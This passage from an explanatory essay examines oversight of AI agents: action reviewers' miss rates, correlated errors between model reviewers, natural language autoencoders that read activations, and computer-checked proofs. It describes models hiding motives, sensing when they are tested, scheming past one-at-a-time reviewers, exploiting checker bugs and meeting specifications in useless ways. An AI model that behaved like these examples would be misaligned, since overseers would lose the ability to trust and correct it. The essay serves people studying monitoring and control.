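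An outside stress test found a far higher miss rate. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode allowed 115 of 142 overreaching actions (81%) and blocked 19.8% of acceptable ones. Some of the overreaching actions would have skipped the reviewer, but the miss rate was still 70.3% for the kinds it does check. The test varied how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was, so its cases may have been harder than Anthropic's. Whether or not they were, a miss rate from one set of cases is a poor guide to the rate on another.

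Anthropic made auto mode the default for many of its customers in August 2026, after comparing it with human review. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers in a coding session, during which the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it only about 5% of the time.

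The study shows how badly people do when they have to approve one small action after another. It is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers were working in somebody else's test environment and had little to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

It also reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of the users who reject a plan may just want a small change, but people still seem to pay more attention to a single plan than to a stream of separate actions. This is a reason to give the grid engineers a four-page summary instead of 10,000 requests.

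Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic also gave the reviewer more information, such as whether the agent is about to send code to a public or a private site. After these changes, the reviewer's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The new information mostly describes the user's system, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its actions. A similar rule might work for the grid, where a reviewer could receive the network map and the hospital's power records but not the planner's arguments.

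OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a reviewer that checks only actions outside a restricted area called a sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustration in which 720 of 10,000 actions reach the reviewer and it refuses 7. In tests it refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't protect against scheming, because a scheming model could make a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Each of the 300 relay edits could also look harmless, so a reviewer that judged them one at a time might approve them all.

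### Errors that two models share

The engineers could add another reviewer, but its value would depend on how often both reviewers miss the same fault. Suppose reviewers A and B miss fractions *a* and *b* of all faults. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two reviewers always miss exactly the same faults. Then

P(both miss) = *ab* + ρ × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

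If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, the probability that both miss the same fault is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That is 1% when their misses are independent and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, so out of 1,000 harmful steps, 10 or 55 would get past both reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, a fault that got past one reviewer would have a 55% chance of getting past the other.

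The engineers could estimate the correlation by planting faults in practice plans. If they planted 200 and each reviewer missed 20, independent reviewers would have about two misses in common. If they had 11 in common, the correlation would be 0.5. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault the engineers had thought of.

In Li and colleagues' security study, all three models on the jury made the same error. They accepted a model's claim that hidden characters in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy of it. The claim was wrong because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same character. All three jury models were from OpenAI, so their agreement was little better evidence than a single verdict.

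Choosing reviewers from different companies may help less than the engineers would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

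In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even after allowing for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Models acting as judges also favoured models similar to themselves. A more capable reviewer may therefore miss fewer faults, but those it misses are more likely to be ones the other reviewer also missed.

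Both papers mostly measure answers to test questions, so they don't show how correlated two reviewers of a grid plan would be. But their results make it unsafe to assume that the reviewers are independent.

Giving reviewers different evidence might reduce the overlap. Anthropic regards its action reviewer and trace monitoring as complementary. The action reviewer may catch a rule-breaking action proposed by a model that hides its bad reasoning, while trace monitoring may reveal the intentions of a model whose actions look harmless. The engineers could have one reviewer read the planner's trace and another compare the plan with the network map. This could help even if both reviewers ran on the same model, though they would share any gaps in what that model knows about power grids.

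## Translating a model's internal states into text

A planner could move 300 relays to one account for a reason that it never writes in its reasoning trace and that no single action reveals. Reviewers of its trace and its actions might both miss that reason, but the planner's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, might still contain it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's method for turning activations into English. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, one that compresses data and one that restores it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed form is a few short passages of text.

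This gives overseers a summariser that doesn't rely on the planner's own words. But while the engineers can check a four-page summary against the plan, however slowly, they can't check a description of an activation against the activation itself, which is several thousand numbers they can't interpret.

### The verbaliser and the reconstructor

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers, and every layer computes a new list of numbers for that token. An autoencoder reads one such list at a time, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic builds it from three copies of the model it wants to study:

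- The target is an unchanged copy that processes text and supplies the activations.
- The verbaliser receives one activation in the place where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages describing it.
- The reconstructor receives only those passages and tries to reproduce the original activation.

Call the original activation h, the description z and the reconstruction R(z). Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the average of

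‖h − R(z)‖²

or the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction, because the right answer is always available. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, so descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions become more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions / average error from always guessing the mean activation)

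If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the score is 0.7. A score of 0 means the descriptions were no help, and 1 means the reconstructions were perfect.

In this stage, nobody has to say what any activation means. That is useful because, in the diamond vault problem, people could label only the cases they understood. Activation oracles, related models that answer questions about activations, do need examples with known answers. For instance, an assistant is told to bring up quantum paradoxes, and the oracle learns to recognise that instruction from activations later in the conversation.

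The engineers could ask an oracle whether the planner was hiding anything, but the question would suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles with a simple recipe, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. A verbaliser gets no question, so if its output mentions concealment, that is somewhat better evidence than an oracle's answer.

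### Starting from another model's guesses

A fresh copy of the model responds with nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. The researchers therefore began by having Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stopped. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Opus 4.5 had the text but not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what might be going on inside another model.

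This first stage typically brought variance explained to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8, while a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to its initial style. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs ended in garbled text even though the score was rising.

There is a reasonable argument that a high score indicates a true description. Suppose a police artist draws a stranger using only a witness's description, and the sketch is a good likeness. The witness must have passed on real information, most naturally by describing the face correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this in five tests where they knew something that the activation should contain, such as the user's occupation. As the reconstructions improved, the descriptions gave this information more often, although some gains were small. On one test, the autoencoder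 for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

But the loss measures only the distance between two lists of numbers, not whether the text is true. The witness might add that the stranger looks like a thief. If the artist has learned what sort of face this witness means by that, the remark improves the sketch even if the man has never stolen anything. If the artist ignores the remark, the sketch is no worse. The witness and the artist could even develop a private code that produced excellent sketches from descriptions that meant nothing to anyone else.

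To look for a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. They think much more training would probably produce a code eventually.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers investigated early versions that sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue for Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language of the coming reply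 and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

The researchers suspected that somebody had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This is their most convincing case, because the descriptions led to a claim that people could check without trusting the verbaliser.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its earlier answer. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this.

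Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by changing them. Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned this. They changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the model's next line.

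### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about being tested, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

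According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs of such awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

The researchers read activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if even one description mentioned a test. Reading more tokens would probably have raised these percentages, which don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. In the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because 50 tokens from a reply of several thousand usually missed the relevant passage.

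To check the measure, the researchers compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic, and strengthened or weakened an internal signal associated with being tested. It generally changed as they expected, though some differences for the rewritten prompts could have been due to chance. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that a state responding only to artificial wording or benchmark formatting would have passed the same checks. The checks can't establish whether the model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, which an overseer would want to know.

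### An auditing game

Anthropic also tested whether autoencoders could help an AI auditor discover the single hidden motive behind dozens of a model's odd habits. Its researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers then taught the Haiku model to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

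With an autoencoder but no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in fewer than 3%, even with other tools for examining the model's activations. The autoencoder clearly helped, but at a success rate of 13% the auditor would still need about five independent attempts for an even chance of finding the motive. Someone would also have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

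The autoencoder mainly helped the auditor connect the habits to their cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, it found the fictional study almost immediately and the autoencoder added nothing. The results also depended on which layer the autoencoder read. The researchers used one where earlier work had found signs of the motive, while autoencoders for a later layer produced text that mentioned individual biases but not the motive. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

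### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the target was processing. For the rabbit couplet, the verbaliser quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the conversation. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as variance explained rose. Claims about the general subject were true more often than claims about specific details, and even the false details were usually related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a single true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results varied too much to tell whether any particular claim was true.

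Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and looks for confirmation elsewhere. The engineers could do the same. If concealment kept coming up in descriptions of the relay edits, the engineers would have good reason to investigate. But they shouldn't rely on a description that named a particular relay or date, even though their decision may depend on those details.

The evidence that themes are more reliable than details also covers only claims about the text. Engineers would be assuming that the same holds when a verbaliser describes the planner's intentions, which they can't check against the plan.

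### Whether verbalisers report their own knowledge

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might recognise the topic of an activation and fill in the rest from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this with two earlier methods of turning activations into text. Their paper, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, uses "privileged" to mean available only from inside the target.

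Some of the usual tests of verbalisers didn't require access to activations. One asked for facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better verbalising method averaged 64%, and the same model also averaged 64% when given only the text. A good score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a verbaliser can reveal anything the overseer couldn't get from the text.

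Li and colleagues then trained the target, but not the verbaliser, on biographies of invented people with made-up countries, foods and hobbies. Neither method produced a correct answer. When the researchers instead trained only the verbaliser on such biographies, it answered between 12% and 50% of the questions correctly, depending on the method and the question. A faithful translation would have scored zero, because the target had not learned the answers.

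A verbaliser for the grid planner could make the same kind of mistake. If it had learned that saboteurs often use remote accounts, it might describe sabotage whenever the planner processed a step about remote accounts.

Li and colleagues used small models and didn't test autoencoders. In an autoencoder the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, so the two contain nearly the same knowledge. This reduces the mismatch but makes it harder to tell which model's knowledge appears in a description. In the auditing game, for example, the verbaliser was a copy of the misaligned model and so had indirectly learned about the fictional study. An auditor looking for a motive might not care whether it came from the activation or from the verbaliser's own memory, but engineers who wanted to know what the planner was doing at step 7,204 would.

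The best reply comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used versions of four openly available models trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The verbalisers came from the original models and had no training on these versions, but they named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text.

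Some of that text was identical for all three versions of a model. In those parts, the verbaliser gave the right secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the same verbaliser was describing the same text, the difference must have come from the activations. Verbalisers can therefore report some things that a model is hiding. But a single word that the model keeps hinting at is a fairly easy case, and a motive might be much harder to put into words.

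### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Šekrst and Geld have a more basic objection to using reconstruction as a test of truth. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only the part about the words to find the right activation. If the second part were replaced with a false claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction, with no separate penalty for the falsehood.

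Researchers prefer to test an explanation by changing the internal state it describes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates an internal feature for Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about the feature's role, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

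Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can reply that their edited descriptions pass a similar test. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded Opus 4.6 for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference to the activation, as they had with the rabbit. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice but think it could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about them. The experiment also didn't reproduce reliably through Anthropic's public service, and it tested the description by changing the model's activation, without using the reconstruction score.

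### 320 out of 320 against 60.2%

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how much a description's ability to identify an activation can differ from its accuracy. The experiment used one released autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. It compared descriptions by running each through the reconstructor and choosing the one whose reconstruction was closer in direction to the real activation. This method should favour the autoencoder, because the reconstructor had trained with the verbaliser and the comparison used the real activation, which no human overseer could read.

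For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the verbaliser's description with eight descriptions of other conversations. The correct description won all 320 comparisons. The other test, on 35 conversations, compared the verbaliser's descriptions with versions in which another model had changed one claim. For example, a description of a user asking about trademark compliance became one about copyright compliance. The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons, with a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

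The reconstructor was far more sensitive to wording than to truth. Changing one claim to a false one increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, measured as an angle between lists of numbers. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. A paraphrase by an outside model typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as switching to another conversation's description did, so a private code doesn't explain the sensitivity to wording.

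In that case, the engineers would know that a description belonged to step 7,204 but would have little idea whether the planner was protecting the hospital's supply or cutting it off.

This result comes from only one autoencoder for one small model, and covers only claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation. Results might be better or worse for claims about a model's intentions. Denamganaï also had to assume that the verbaliser's original descriptions were true. Since verbalisers invent details, some pairs may have contained no true version, which would move the result towards 50%.

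Other work on Qwen2.5-7B supports this. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that the reconstruction measurably depended on only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because when a topic was known to be present, the method detected it only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to have relied on the gist.

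Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) went further by replacing the initial summaries with entirely implausible ones. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as usual, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Denamganaï reports that it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the ordinary version. An AI judge found only 7.6% of the ordinary version's statements plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. That decline is worse than what Anthropic reported for its own models, where the rate of false claims stayed flat, but the two studies used different models and judged claims differently. Zhang and Turner's result makes it hard to treat even a good reconstruction score as evidence that a description is true.

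### Proposed repairs

Denamganaï suggests adding a term to the training objective that rewards descriptions for separating true accounts from false ones. Developers could easily produce both kinds of account for claims about a text, but for claims about intentions they would again need to know what the model's internal states encode. Denamganaï proposes creating internal states deliberately, for instance by altering activations directly, and using another method to confirm that the change worked as intended. This could provide correct answers for the states that researchers know how to create.

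Dingeto proposes training the target model to make its activations easier to read. As the model learns to predict text, training also adjusts it when linear predictors fail to recover chosen facts from its activations. Afterwards, an overseer can train a new linear predictor to check the verbaliser's claims about those facts.

Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a very small language model. The chosen facts were whether particular words appeared in the text. The verbaliser's statements about these words were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a model without the extra training. The probe did much better, separating true claims from false ones with an AUROC of about 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training.

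The probe also worked when an adversary inserted lies chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. These lies lowered the score about 87% less than a lie normally would, but the probe still detected them with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for a probe on the ordinary model.

Training with 64 chosen words did not clearly reduce the model's ability to predict text, but training with 512 did. Developers have to build the method into training, and its effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless they maintain it. The method also shows only that a model stores a fact, not that it uses the fact. The planner's developers might use it to track which hospitals have power at each step, because they could work out the correct answers from a simulation. They couldn't do the same for a hidden objective, because they would have no correct answers to train on.

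Autoencoders also take a lot of compute to use. Anthropic's produce about 500 tokens of description for each activation. If the grid plan ran to 500,000 tokens, describing the activation at every token would produce about 250 million tokens, and the engineers would need another summariser to read them. Torrielli and colleagues found that, on three of their four datasets, describing a well-chosen 5% of positions produced a description of the threat 95.8% as often as describing every position. Describing 5% of the grid plan's positions would still produce 12.5 million tokens. Torrielli and colleagues also knew what kind of threat they were looking for, and had labelled examples to learn which positions to describe.

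### Anthropic's position in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team once mainly tried to fully explain how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now gives more weight to safety work that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that monitors may learn less from outputs and reasoning traces as models improve. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

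Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The engineers still couldn't treat a step as safe just because a monitor had reported nothing about it. The autoencoder might have read the wrong layer or skipped the important token, or the planner's motive might take a form that a verbaliser can't express.

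## Computer-checked proofs too long for anyone to read

A computer can test every step of a mathematical proof, even one that no person could finish reading. This gives people a much better check on some AI work in mathematics than they have on a verbaliser's description of an activation, because nobody can compare the description with the activation and see whether it is true.

The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero is a complex number whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable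 proofs, without an ordinary paper. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, a machine-generated prose draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge considered it unreadable.

At one line a minute, the Lean version would take one person about 140 years to read full-time. But a day after the release, the people who develop and use Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

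### Why nobody has to trust the prover

In Lean, a proof is a piece of data that a program can inspect. A proof of "if A, then B" works like a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Giving it a proof of C instead is an error, like typing a word into a calculator. A small program called the kernel checks every use of such a function and rejects any with the wrong kind of input.

The kernel applies the same rules whether a person, an AI or a random process wrote the proof. According to lecture notes from MIT, the search for a proof can therefore be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, as long as the kernel accepts the result. The kernel also checks the whole proof, whereas a sample of the grid plan's steps could easily miss a single bad one. For Alpöge's results, a checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems they depend on.

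A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement or assume what it was meant to prove. The mathematicians and programmers who checked this one dealt with those risks in five steps:

1. **The statement.** They used a formal version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it 20 months before anyone had a proof.
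2. **The build.** Dozens of people compiled the library and exported the same raw proof file from it.
3. **The match.** They wrote a short "challenge" file that gave the statement and left the proof blank. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.
4. **The axioms.** They listed everything the proof assumed without proving it, and found only Lean's three standard axioms.
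5. **Other checkers.** They ran the exported file through several kernels that different people had written in different programming languages.

The statement is short enough for a mathematician to read in a minute. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the Lean version, which in ordinary notation is

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

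where Re(s) is the real part of s. The zeta function has no ordinary value at 1, so the statement excludes that point.

The third and fifth steps also guard against a prover that is trying to cheat. A Lean file can change how Lean interprets a statement, so a theorem may not mean what it appears to mean. It can also run code while it compiles, which might interfere with the checking. Lean's reference manual therefore recommends writing the challenge file in a trusted environment, and lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that need this precaution. The exported file contains only data, so it can't run code.

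The fourth step matters because an author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, then prove it in one line. Lean's standard axioms are much more modest. One, for example, lets an author pick an element from any non-empty collection.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, as did Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude Code only helped to run the checkers, which produced the verdicts. This matters because a reviewer from the same model family as the prover would normally be a weak check. Both published their logs and files so that others could repeat the runs.

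Two older checkers stopped without giving a verdict because they didn't support one of the constructions in the proof. A newer version that supported it accepted the proof. A summariser that stopped when it reached something it couldn't handle would be much more useful to the engineers than one that wrote a confident paragraph anyway.

### What people still have to trust

The checks replace trust in Claude with trust in a few other things. The formal statement and the definitions it uses must match what mathematicians mean by them. Lean's logic must be free of contradictions, at least one checker must apply it correctly, and the computers must run that checker properly.

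Checkers do have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar, an expert in formal verification, posted an AI-assisted Lean proof that some number never reaches 1, without identifying the number. The Chinese news site IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reports that the kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition, and that Kumar found the same method could make Lean accept a plain falsehood. Another researcher reduced the fault to a short example, and Lean's developers had a repair ready about an hour after he reported it. Alpöge's proof used a later version of Lean.

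*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of such discoveries in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding bugs. Some people worried that an AI agent might secretly exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, hadn't seen an agent do this without being told to try.

Running several checkers helps if their bugs differ, but they could all share a flaw in Lean's logic. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. This proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound, and somebody also had to check the proof. People therefore still have to trust set theory and a few well-studied programs, but they can examine these without knowing anything about Claude.

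Human review of long proofs has often given less assurance than this. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* discusses the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. After four years, a panel of 12 referees was "99% sure" that it was right. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which took until 2014.

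Software can't confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were wrong, every checker could accept a proof about some other function. Experts in Lean and number theory have examined the definition, and Loeffler and Stoll's project used this part of the library to prove known results about primes. A badly wrong definition would probably have interfered with those proofs.

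### A true result that nobody understands yet

The mathematician Daniel Litt described Alpöge's proof as "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so many care more about the methods used to prove it than about the result. They might use those methods on other problems, but a list of checked steps doesn't show which ideas matter.

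Mathematicians had faced the same difficulty in September, when OpenAI released a 166-page AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes mathematicians who believed the proof but could learn little from it.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that the theorems are identical to the original ones and that six kernels accepted the new version. This version compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, so many more people can repeat the check. Reading it at a line a minute would take about eight months. A longer edition, of about 300,000 lines, is meant to be easier to follow. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and no mathematician had read the whole of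 it when IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* appeared.

In this case, an AI can shorten the proof without anyone having to trust that the new version is still valid. If Claude had left out a necessary step, the kernels would have rejected it. There is no comparable check when a summariser reduces the grid plan to four pages.

An explanation in ordinary language doesn't have this protection. Rubinstein used Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini to write a 265-page guide to the proof. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one central inequality, and that inequality from 13 further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader with only the guide would not have a proof. But the guide lists its gaps, and the reader knows that the Lean version is complete.

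Some parts of an explanation can be checked on their own. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the proof into 14 components and links each step to the Lean code. One step is that a certain bound on sums over primes implies the hypothesis. Two kernels have checked that implication separately, so a reader can rely on it without following its proof. No kernel has checked the atlas's plain-English account of why the bound holds.

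The certificate covers only the code. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof both as a paper and as Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who studied the paper to learn why the checked proof works could therefore have been studying a different argument, even if the paper is also correct.

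A bad explanation of a computer-checked proof mostly wastes mathematicians' time, since it can't make the theorem false. But the engineers would use their summary to decide whether to act on the plan, and they would have no separate proof that the plan works unless somebody could write down exactly what it must achieve.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Even a simple requirement can be hard to write down. Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof that it works. The developer writes this specification:

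for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

If a specification requires only that a program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two items to compare. The proof of this is valid and every kernel accepts it, even though the program is useless.

The table shows what can happen as the developer adds requirements. The input is 3, 1, 1, and the developer wants 1, 1, 3.

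| Specification | A program that meets it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Return an empty list | Nothing |
| It also has the same length as the input | Return a list of zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in it also comes from the input | Repeat the smallest number | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every number in the input also appears in it | List each different number once, then repeat the largest | 1, 3, 3 |
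| It is in ascending order, and each number appears exactly as often as in the input | Sort the list | 1, 1, 3 |

The last specification determines the output but doesn't limit the running time. A program could try every possible order until it found the right one, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders.

A second AI could help the developer find these mistakes by looking for programs that meet the specification but don't do what the developer wants. A single example, such as a program that returns the empty list, would show the fault, and the developer could confirm it in seconds. But if the AI found no example, the specification might still be wrong.

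### How well AI writes specifications

AI models have improved rapidly at writing programs and proving them correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs that provably met them. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

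In those tasks, the specification came with the problem. *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether models could write a specification from an ordinary description of a program. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the test, wrote one that was both sound and complete for 51.0% of the tasks. It wrote correct code for 61.4% and completed a proof for only 3.6%, with one attempt at each. The proof figure is out of date now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Models have presumably become better at writing specifications too, but a kernel can't detect when a specification fails to capture what the developer intended.

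A stronger prover doesn't remove that problem. A weak prover may fail on a faulty specification, which might lead the developer to check the specification again. A strong one will find the program that returns an empty list and correctly prove that it meets the specification.

Faults also occur where a proven program depends on things outside the proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that came with proofs and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions about things the proofs relied on, such as the network, the files and the verification tools. The grid plan would rely on far more, including contractors, roads and the weather.

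Formal verification already works well where people can state the rules precisely. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta mentions that engineers use it on chip designs and that researchers in France have used it to find bugs in software for calculating family benefits. The French researchers could start from written rules about who receives what, but the engineers redesigning a city's grid have no written rules that define a good redesign.

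### Code that arrives with its own proof

A plan might still come with proof that it meets a few important requirements. Computer scientists worked out how to attach such proofs to programs in the 1990s. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula considered a computer that has to run a stranger's program, such as one that sorts incoming network traffic inside the operating system. The computer's owner can't tell just by looking at the program whether it will overwrite memory it shouldn't touch.

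Necula's solution gives the hard work to the stranger:

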